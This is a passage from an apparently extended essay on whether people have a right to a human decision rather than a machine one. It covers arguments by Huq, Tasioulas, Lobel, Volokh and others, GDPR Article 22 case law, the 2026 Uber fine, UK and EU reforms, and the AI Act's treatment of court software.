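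A related complaint is that a machine judges a person by what similar people did. Huq replies that human judgement also relies on generalisations, but he thinks the complaint has some merit and explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because of those odds. A friend believes it is blue because she walks past and sees it. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Her evidence, unlike the owner's, depended on what the screen was showing at that moment.

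This matters when a court decides what somebody did. If courts punished people because nine in ten people like them are guilty, members of that group would gain little by obeying the law, so the threat of punishment would stop deterring them. Huq accepts that objection for findings about the past but not for predictions, which make up most government uses of machine learning. Ilse's claim is harder to classify. Whether she can work is a fact about her now, and a score based on other people's files is rather like the absent owner's belief about the screen.

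**Wider social harms.** Automation makes decisions cheaper, so the state may make more of them. Officials may trust the machine too much, and whoever holds the data gains power over everyone else. Without judges to adapt it, the law may also stop changing. Huq shares several of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because scattered claimants who each decide whether to complain can do little to restrain a powerful agency. He points out that procedural rights have a disappointing record in American criminal justice, as does consent in protecting privacy online. Audits, or breaking up concentrations of power, would address the harms more directly. This shows that the right would not be enough by itself, but an agency could be subject to both audits and appeals.

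### How appeals can add mistakes

Huq's most original argument is that a right to human review can increase the total number of wrong decisions. He divides the people a machine refuses into the Catherine Taylors, refused by mistake, and the "Elizabeth Taylors", refused correctly. Both groups will appeal if a human might say yes, and some of the Elizabeth Taylors will lie.

Suppose that an agency wrongly refuses to pay 30 people and rightly refuses 270. A hundred of them appeal, in the same proportions, so the reviewer sees 10 people who were wrongly refused and 90 who were rightly refused. If she decides four in five cases correctly in each group, she reverses 8 wrong refusals but mistakenly pays 18 people. The number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 40. With this mix of appeals, she would have to be right more than nine times in ten to reduce the total.

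Comparing the total number of mistakes assumes that both kinds are equally bad. If leaving a disabled person without income is more than two and a quarter times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, then correcting 8 wrongful denials outweighs making 18 mistaken payments, and the appeals are worth having. Huq objects that mistaken payments also do harm, because the money could have gone to someone in need, and that a mistaken release on bail may lead to a violent crime. That is a good reason to weigh the two mistakes separately for each kind of decision. A higher total number of mistakes therefore doesn't settle whether the appeals did harm.

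The example also assumes that both groups appeal equally often. People who know that the agency has a fact wrong might appeal more often. Huq expects wealth and know-how to matter more than merit, and develops the point in a later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In 2020 the pandemic led exam boards to replace school-leaving exams with predicted grades, and critics alleged that the British grades were biased. Huq argues that if the predictions favoured wealthy schools, individual appeals would make things worse, because richer families are better at appealing and nobody appeals against a grade that is too high.

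Huq's evidence that reviewers add mistakes comes mostly from criminal justice. In the studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score generally made the predictions less accurate. He also cites the period after 2005, when the US Supreme Court stopped requiring federal judges to follow a set of sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. This is weaker evidence of mistakes, because differences between judges don't show which of them is right.

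One of Huq's own examples counts against his argument. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. By 2015 it had flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of those accusations were false. When people worked with the system over the same period, about 44% of accusations were false. Huq comments in Psyche that this second rate is not much better than flipping a coin, but the difference is still large for the people accused, unless the two sets of cases were very different. His argument about appeals works when the machine is already good, but a right to a human may be most valuable when the machine makes many mistakes. Claimants also cannot rely on the agency to notice those mistakes. Michigan imposed heavy penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

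### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. If Ilse's software is calibrated, about 70 out of 100 claimants with a score of 70 don't qualify, and about 30 do.

Calibration therefore has limited value. An agency that refuses everyone with a score of 70 wrongly refuses those 30 people, although the software is working as intended. A calibrated score can even be useless. If 45 of every 100 claimants don't qualify, giving every claimant a score of 45 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agency distinguish those who qualify from those who don't.

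The total can also hide an error. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people with a score of 70 have back injuries, and that 25 of them don't qualify, compared with 45 of the other 50. The total is still 70, but the people with back injuries should have had a score of 50. With that score, Ilse might have received her benefit. An auditor who checked only the total would miss the error.

Even a score that is calibrated for each group can burden one group more than another. For example, an agency might score 100 claimants in each of two towns, refusing everyone who scores 80 and paying everyone who scores 20. If the scores are calibrated in both towns, 80% of the people who score 80 don't qualify, and neither do 20% of the people who score 20. In the first town, 50 people score 80 and 50 score 20, so the agency wrongly refuses 10 of the 50 people who qualify, or 20%. In the second, 10 people score 80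 and 90 score 20, so it wrongly refuses 2 of the 74 who qualify, or about 3%. Huq reports a mathematical result of this kind, that the usual measures of error can't all be equal across groups at once. Somebody therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, however good the engineering is.

Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. He means a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the last part needs much more work. How people would enforce the right is also unsettled. The article calls it "justiciable", meaning courts could apply it, but the essay in Psyche recommends compulsory audits or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits. An audit might fix the software for everyone without getting Ilse the money she should have had.

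### How much of a trial this leaves to machines

Huq himself says that a machine shouldn't decide when the judgement is a moral one, or when there is nothing suitable for it to predict. Critics of software that rates schoolteachers, for example, say that no available measure captures what a teacher contributes.

These limits leave little for a machine to do in a criminal case. It could help with bail by predicting whether the defendant will return to court if released, although some critics doubt that anyone can measure a propensity to violence. Group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence for establishing what she did in the past, and whether she acted reasonably is partly a moral question. At sentencing, software could estimate the risk that she will offend again, but not how much that risk should count. Huq concludes that machine learning is no substitute for the judge in a complex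 civil or criminal dispute. A judge who wants to keep people at the centre of justice could accept most of his article.

Tasioulas and Huq have different reasons for keeping human judges. Tasioulas would keep them even if a machine judged equally well, whereas Huq's argument rests on the limits of what machines could do in 2020. He expected those limits to last for the foreseeable future, but only as long as nobody can "settle morals by machine". Language models can now produce long moral arguments. If one came to do this as well as judges do, Huq's case for keeping it out of the courtroom would no longer hold.

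Huq's limits may also exclude more machine decisions outside the courtroom than he intends. Ilse's software predicts what caseworkers decided in the past, not whether she can work. If the agency has no records that come closer to measuring ability to work, then by his own rule the software shouldn't decide her claim.

### From permission to duty

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he argues that if machines do better in the respects that matter, that is already a case against a right to a worse human decision. He adds that people often wait years for a perfunctory human hearing. He makes exceptions for one-off circumstances and fundamental value choices, but expects that people may eventually call for a right to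 a *machine* decision in some cases.

The standards "better" and "well-calibrated" can give different results. A system that meets every industry standard might still do worse than an experienced caseworker, and a badly flawed one might still do better than an exhausted caseworker. Coglianese's wording has the advantage of requiring a comparison with the people who would otherwise decide.

Lobel goes further and proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. The law would sometimes even forbid a human to intervene. Her model is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She would compare humans and machines on six points:

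- how well each performs now
- how many people each can serve
- how far each can explain itself
- how easily others can detect its failures
- how likely it is to improve
- who is liable when it goes wrong

One of her examples is the clearing of old criminal records. American law often entitles people to this, but they have to apply for it. If the state found the eligible people and cleared their records automatically, the burden would move from them to the state. This is a strong case for automation because the rule is fairly definite and the decision takes nothing away from anyone. It resembles the one-way designs that let a machine approve a request but not refuse it.

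A duty to let software *refuse* claims needs much more support. Officials and claimants may not agree on what counts as a good decision about disability, whereas pilots and engineers agree on what it means to hold an altitude. Lobel's six points can also conflict, and she gives no rule for weighing them. If the software makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker but nobody can find its mistakes, it's unclear whether it has outperformed the caseworker. Forbidding intervention would be especially risky then, since an unusual case may be where a person could have caught a mistake.

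### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Huq leaves hard court cases to people, but Eugene Volokh, whose focus on results Tasioulas rejected, would not. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten human judges would decide the same cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human competitor's do. It doesn't have to match the best judge, since it wouldn't be replacing that judge.

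Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness as the test because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and even one lawyer may find several answers defensible. A reader can still say whether an opinion convinced her. The test also suggests a way to build an AI judge. Software that can write a persuasive brief for either side could write an opinion for every possible result and then adopt the most persuasive one. Courts would first use it to draft opinions for human judges. If the judges almost never had to change the drafts, courts could let it decide cases without review, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once she becomes a partner. Businesses could try it earlier in private arbitration. Volokh thinks that using it as a judge in American courts would generally require constitutional change.

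The weakness is that a sufficiently good advocate can persuade people of things that are wrong. Volokh relies on the panel's long experience of resisting manipulation, and asks what more anyone could want from an opinion than expert acceptance. One could also want the panel to reject an opinion for the wrong side. If the program wrote an opinion against Ilse that convinced the panel as thoroughly as its opinion in her favour, the panel's approval would be evidence that the program writes well, but little evidence that it judges well. Organisers could check this by giving different panels opposite opinions in the same case.

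Volokh himself doesn't trust persuasion as a test when the dispute is about facts. For those disputes, he would use cases in which the truth is known, for instance because decisive evidence turned up later, and see whether the program finds the truth as often as human judges do. This is a better test, but it would be hard to run for disability claims, since a later document rarely proves how much pain somebody was in.

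### Whether the machine makes the same decision

All these proposals compare a person and a machine at the same task. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), argue that the task changes when a machine does it. They describe an "Awful Human Argument", which concludes that machines decide better because people are biased, impulsive and inconsistent. They accept that people often decide badly, but argue that this doesn't show that machines decide well. In their view, human and machine decision-making differ in kind rather than only in quality.

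They argue that software changes the decision because it works best with factors that can be counted. Once it is in use, those factors tend to gain weight and the others lose it, even if nobody intended that. A university could be completely consistent by admitting students on grades and test scores alone, but it also wants unusual talents and a varied class, so it deliberately treats some applicants inconsistently. A court may put great effort into predicting whether someone will offend again without asking how much that risk should affect the sentence. There is no single correct sentence to measure accuracy against, because the right length depends on what punishment is for. Even the prediction is unstable, since prison itself affects whether someone offends again.

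Solove and Matsumi also fear that automated systems would spread bias more widely. A biased system applies the same bias to every case, whereas human officials differ, so some people get one who is not prejudiced. They are right, but Huq points out that an agency can examine and correct one system more easily than the habits of a thousand officials. Scale makes a fault more harmful while it lasts but may make it easier to correct, so a lot depends on whether anyone checks for faults.

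The two sides partly agree. Solove and Matsumi quote Huq's statement that machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element, but they disagree with him about how many decisions have one. They say accuracy is only one aim in decisions such as college admissions and credit scoring. Their point about counting has weakened since 2024, because a language model can read both the boxes Ilse ticked and her own description of a bad day. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give that description relative to a hospital report.

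Counting the mistakes on either side also requires a standard for what a correct decision about Ilse would be. If the correct decision is whatever caseworkers usually decided, software trained on their decisions starts with an advantage. If it depends on whether she could have held a job, the agency would need information it may never get about what happened to the people it refused.

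## The GDPR's limit on fully automated decisions

Huq and Tasioulas disagree about whether people should have a right to a human decision. A limited version of that right has existed in Europe since 1978, when France included it in a statute on computer files. The EU adopted its own version in 1995 and later replaced it with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through their national identification numbers. The scandal led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Most of the law dealt with what data organisations could collect and combine, but its second article addressed the danger that a judge or an official would accept a computer's description of a person instead of forming their own view.

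That article was stricter with courts than with anyone else. A court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could not rest on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. A French caseworker could therefore consider a personality score alongside other factors, but a judge could not. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) applies "solely" to court decisions as well, but the 1978 text did not. France has kept the rule for courts, and neither of the EU's later versions goes as far.

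The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission gave different reasons for this right during drafting. In 1990 it feared that powerful institutions would use the data they held to make decisions about people, who would lose any influence on the result. In 1992 it warned that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and indisputable, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

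Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive was a good answer to the 1990 concern about decisions made without human involvement, because it brought a person back into the process. It did little about the 1992 concern that officials would give a computer's output too much weight. An official who does so is still taking part in the decision, so a rule about decisions based *solely* on automated processing doesn't clearly cover it. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness, which the Court of Justice has since had to address.

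When the EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, lenders and employers were already scoring applicants online, and companies could build profiles from what people read and bought. In a recital, a paragraph that guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, the drafters raised concerns about inaccurate data and discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin and health. They named profiling in the rule and dropped the condition that the processing had to be meant to evaluate somebody. They also attached fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

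### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example, so Ilse's refusal letter has a legal effect.

A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. In guidelines it revised in February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party considered how far a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against anyone. According to Rijo, most advertising does not have a similarly significant effect.

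Most disputes are about the word "solely". The Working Party's test is whether someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has considered all the relevant data and given the decision more than a token review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

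The test concerns the reviewer's position and work, not how often she disagrees with the software. A caseworker who examined forty files properly would pass even if she agreed with the software every time, but she would fail if she overturned every tenth refusal without reading it. This is sensible because agreement may only mean that the software was right, though it leaves regulators without a simple number to check.

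### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak ground for a public agency. It must be freely given, and the GDPR's drafters doubted that it could be when a public authority has so much more power than the person. Ilse could hardly refuse if the software were the only way to get her benefit. A bank could rely on consent much more easily if it offered customers a choice between an instant answer from software and a clerk's answer in a week.

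The contract ground depends on what "necessary" means. The Working Party read the word narrowly: automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would do. Its guidelines say automation may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't realistically have people read them all. A small lender whose clerk could read each application in ten minutes would find it much harder to show that automation is necessary.

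Public authorities usually need a law that authorises fully automated decisions, and these laws set different limits. In Germany, software may issue an ordinary administrative decision by itself if a law allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. The rule for social benefits is looser and permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case individually. France opened much of its administration to automated decisions in 2018. Its Constitutional Council then ruled that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the sole basis of a decision. French law also forbids fully automated decisions on administrative appeals.

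Under the German benefits rule, Ilse's case would depend on whether being unable to get out of bed one day in three counted as a reason to give her file to an official, and on how the agency searched for such reasons. If software did the searching and its form had no question about bad days, nobody would see the reason.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards too, but Article 22 leaves their content to the legislature. Sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, can be used in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Ilse's hospital reports are health data, so her agency would need a law that meets this higher standard.

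Article 22 therefore doesn't reserve any decision for people. It would even allow a parliament to set up an automated court for small civil claims, as long as the statute had adequate safeguards, although the right to a fair hearing might still prevent this. Tasioulas would find that too permissive. Huq would find that Article 22 regulates the wrong thing, because it applies based on whether a person took part and doesn't require the machine to be well calibrated.

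### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Read literally, Article 22 is a right that people have to exercise. It gives them "the right not to be subject" to a fully automated decision, and it appears among the GDPR's individual rights, directly after the right to object. On this reading, an agency could automate every decision and stop only for the people who complained. The Working Party instead read the article as a prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anybody complains. The difference is important because people who don't know that a machine refused them won't invoke the right.

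The exceptions support the Working Party's reading. If automation were lawful until someone objected, an organisation would have no reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. A defender of the literal reading can answer that the exceptions show when an objection fails. That explanation works for contracts and statutes but works badly for consent, because people who object can also withdraw their consent at any time, which removes the ground for rejecting their objection.

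The Court of Justice sided with the Working Party in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. It called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke. However, the judgment was mainly about who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

### One refused loan

Suppose that Ilse, who is not receiving her benefit, asks a bank for a €4,000 loan to adapt her car. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, which rates her at 38 out of 100. A clerk sees the score and sends a refusal. When Ilse complains, the bank says that a human made the decision, and the agency says that it only supplied the score.

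A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against the company. She challenged that decision in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

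The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden judges had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the agency would owe Ilse no explanation, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

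The ruling partly fixes the old mismatch, because a score can now count as a solely automated decision even if a clerk signs the letter. But the Court set no numerical threshold for strong reliance. Suppose Ilse's bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 40. That looks like strong reliance, yet careful clerks might have reached the same results from payslips and bank statements. Applicants whose scores conflict with their other papers would provide better evidence. If ten people had low scores but secure salaries and large savings, and the clerks refused nine of them, the clerks evidently gave the other papers very little weight.

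The agency also needs a legal ground for its decision. It has no contract with Ilse, and she never consented to the scoring, so its safest basis would be a law. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection act provides a valid basis, which they seriously doubted. If a valid ground exists, Ilse should be able to have a person at the agency review her score, though that person can only correct it and can't lend her money.

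It is hard to contest a score without knowing how the agency arrived at it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough.

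The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017.

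Ilse's agency might write that she would have scored 55 if she had paid two phone bills on time. She could then check whether the bills were hers, and a right to contest works well for correcting that kind of mistake. But the letter could be true and still omit something important, such as that her score also depends on her postcode. She would learn this only if the agency had tested a different postcode and told her the result.

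The agency can no longer refuse to disclose information just by citing trade secrecy. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against Ilse's. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Under these judgments Ilse can get the true reason for the decision, but they don't entitle her to the loan.

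### The fine against Uber

The largest sanction under Article 22 so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It would be the second-largest fine ever issued under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some whose customer ratings stayed low. In its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, describes this as a violation of a prohibition. It also notes that drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked, which helps explain how a temporary suspension can be significant enough for Article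 22 to apply.

Uber disputes the findings. It says suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to a version of the Reuters story on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. The company also points to human reviews and says drivers could challenge decisions. But the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, argued that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

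Uber and Verdier may be talking about different steps in the legal test. A review on request is one of the safeguards that make a decision lawful when one of the exceptions covers it. Without an exception, the decision itself breaks the prohibition, and even a good appeals process can't make it lawful afterwards. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

The case also shows how slow enforcement of the rule can be. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The French and Dutch authorities worked on it together because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. A driver removed by the software in 2019 learned seven years later that this had probably been unlawful, and the fine itself doesn't compensate him.

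### Decisions that Article 22 does not reach

Article 22 offers nothing to a person whose case a human being has properly considered with a machine's help. If Ilse's caseworker reads the whole file and gives the score of 71 moderate weight, the decision isn't solely automated. The score may still be wrong, and may still have made the difference. In that situation Ilse also loses her clearest claim to an explanation of the score, because that claim is tied to automated decisions. She keeps her general rights under the GDPR, such as access to her data and the correction of mistakes in it. (Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies to decision support as well.)

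The SCHUFA judgment narrows this gap where officials rely heavily on a score. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the new test to software that sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court because the answer depended on how far the advisers let the result guide them. The same inquiry at Ilse's agency would need evidence about the caseworkers' habits, which she doesn't have and the agency has little reason to collect.

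Criminal justice, including the work of the criminal courts, falls under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides appropriate safeguards. The directive makes no exception for contract or consent, so a defendant could not agree to an automated verdict to get a faster decision.

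Article 11 gives less protection in other ways. It requires only human intervention as a safeguard, while the chance to state one's view and challenge the decision appears only in a recital. It also has the same gap for decision support, which matters more here because software in criminal justice is often used to give a judge or police officer a risk score. A defendant could argue that the SCHUFA test should apply to such scores because the wording is so similar, but the Court of Justice set that test when interpreting the GDPR.

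The Court has been stricter about police use of airline passenger records. EU law requires airlines to give these records to the authorities, who screen them automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A person must review each match before anyone acts on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court ruled that the screening criteria may not come from a self-learning system that can change them without human involvement. One reason was that such a system may be so opaque that nobody can understand why it picked out a particular passenger. The human review would then have little value, and the passenger would find it hard to challenge the result in court. The ruling goes further than Article 22 or Article 11 because it restricts the type of system used even when a person reviews the results.

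### Britain's change of default

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026. They generally allow an organisation to make significant decisions by machine alone without relying on one of the three exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

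For a loan, the British rules may differ little from the EU's in practice. A French bank that relies on the contract exception owes its customer much the same safeguards as a British bank does. The difference is greater for an organisation that would find it hard to qualify for an exception, such as a credit agency that has no dealings with the people it scores. In the EU, the agency needs an exception before it can make fully automated decisions, whereas in Britain it mainly needs a procedure for complaints. The British approach leaves more of the work to the person affected, who has to notice the decision and respond to it.

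The British Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data. A solely automated decision that uses health data still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal ground. Ilse's disability claim, unlike her car loan application, would therefore get roughly the same protection in London as in Paris.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen the EU's rule too. In November 2025, it proposed changes to the GDPR and other data rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. These changes are not law, although the package's separate proposal on the AI Act now is. They would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed, but only on the three existing grounds. They would also let an organisation rely on the contract ground "regardless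 of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The Commission's reason was legal certainty, which is a fair concern. A human could take almost any decision about a contract, if slowly and at some cost. If automation doesn't count as necessary whenever a human could decide instead, the contract exception hardly ever applies, and a lender can't know in advance whether it does. A shopper who wants an answer within a minute may also prefer an automated decision.

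EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the rewrite would weaken the structure of Article 22 and might make it easier for organisations to justify automated decisions whenever a contract is involved. The first objection is weaker than the second, because "allowed only if" and "prohibited unless" are logically equivalent. The prohibition could therefore survive the new wording, even if the sentence no longer began with the person's right.

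The change to the contract ground is substantive, because once it doesn't matter that a person could have made the decision, it is hard to say what would make automation unnecessary. The Commission's recital includes one limit, that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but this does not involve comparing them with a human decision-maker.

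The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit. The Council's presidency circulated an early response, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. According to EDRi, the draft deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital that explained it, which would have left the existing article unchanged.

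On 21 May the presidency circulated a further draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which again included an amendment to Article 22. This version restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, so the SCHUFA reading of those words as a prohibition should carry over. But it kept the Commission's idea about contracts. Under its recital, an organisation isn't barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. The draft would leave the Law Enforcement Directive unchanged for now, and any matching changes would follow once the new regulation is adopted.

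Governments had expected to settle their position at the end of June. A group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from AAVIT, a Czech technology association that welcomed the delay. Ambassadors considered another version on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the mandate's treatment of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft indicates the governments' thinking on automated decisions, but it is not the mandate, because the presidency revised the package again before the ambassadors approved it.

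Parliament is further behind. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft report can still change, and members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb considered 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party harmful to privacy.

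As of 25 October 2026, Parliament had not adopted a position, according to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It must adopt one before negotiations with the Council can begin. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law, and a lender that automates its refusals still has to show that doing so is necessary.

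## The "human-centric" approach and the EU AI Act

Article 22 restricts one kind of decision about an individual. EU policy on AI as a whole starts from the broader idea that AI should be "human-centric", a word that appears in the first article of the AI Act. The rules behind the word reserve very few decisions for people, though a reader could easily take it as a promise that people will make the important ones. Most of the rules only require that somebody be able to supervise the AI system.

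### What the EU's experts meant by the word

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, define the human-centric approach as one that keeps human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. The guidelines base those rights on human dignity and the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings.

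The experts derived seven requirements and put human agency and oversight first. Agency means that people who use a system or are subject to it can make their own informed decisions about it. The experts treated the right in Article 22 as the key to this. For oversight, they described having a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command". A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the experts thought was "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human in command oversees what the system does overall and decides whether and when to use it. The less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

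So even in 2019, AI could be human-centric without a human making each decision. Under the Guidelines, an agency could let software decide Ilse's claim if it had tested the software thoroughly and somebody had the power to withdraw it.

The presidents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles in December 2022. It commits the institutions to preventing the use of AI to pre-empt people's choices, for example about health, education, employment and private life. This would count against software that steered a pupil towards a vocational course before she had considered any others. This commitment fits Ilse's case badly because whether she gets the benefit was never her choice. The Declaration also includes a commitment that algorithmic systems should allow human supervision of all outcomes that affect people's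 safety and fundamental rights, which helps her more. But an official could claim to provide this supervision by glancing at the monthly refusal rate.

### Whether the word can decide a case

One member of the expert group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the Guidelines "deliberately vague" soon after they came out. Metzinger had worked on a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that the group had softened it under pressure from industry. (He still thought the Guidelines were the best text of their kind in the world.)

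An example can test the charge of vagueness. Suppose that caseworkers refuse a disability benefit to 12 of every 100 people who qualify for it, and that software working alone would refuse it to 7. The agency should use the software if human-centric AI means AI that serves people, but keep the caseworkers if it means AI that leaves people in control. The definition includes both ideas and doesn't rank them, so Huq and Tasioulas could both accept it and still disagree about Ilse.

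A defender can reply that a general principle doesn't have to settle cases if it leads to rules that do. The AI Act partly supports this reply. It bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, and gives detailed duties to people who make and use high-risk systems. But none of the 70 definitions it now contains is of "human-centric". One of the Act's aims, as the European Union restated them in 2026, is to promote the *uptake* of human-centric and trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly explain that a high-risk label doesn't prohibit a system, and that the rules promote trust and the use of AI "in sensitive areas". In the Act, then, "human-centric" describes the kind of AI that the EU would like more of. The term doesn't reserve any decisions for people, so readers have to check the Act's individual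 duties to find out which decisions it does reserve.

### When a court's software is high-risk

The Act regulates a system mainly according to its purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 8, which covers the administration of justice, includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also includes AI with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. If Ilse challenges her refusal in court, software that drafts a judgment from her file is high-risk. Recital 61 excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing her name from the judgment before publication.

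Recital 61 is the closest the Act comes to a right to a human judge. Under it, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article of the Act repeats this, and a recital isn't binding by itself. A litigant could cite recital 61 to support a strict reading of the duties on court software, but she couldn't rely on it alone to overturn a national law that created an automated small-claims court. For that, she would need to invoke her right to a fair trial or her country's constitution.

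Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, if they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended*, a law firm's overview, sets out the four conditions, of which a system has to meet one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
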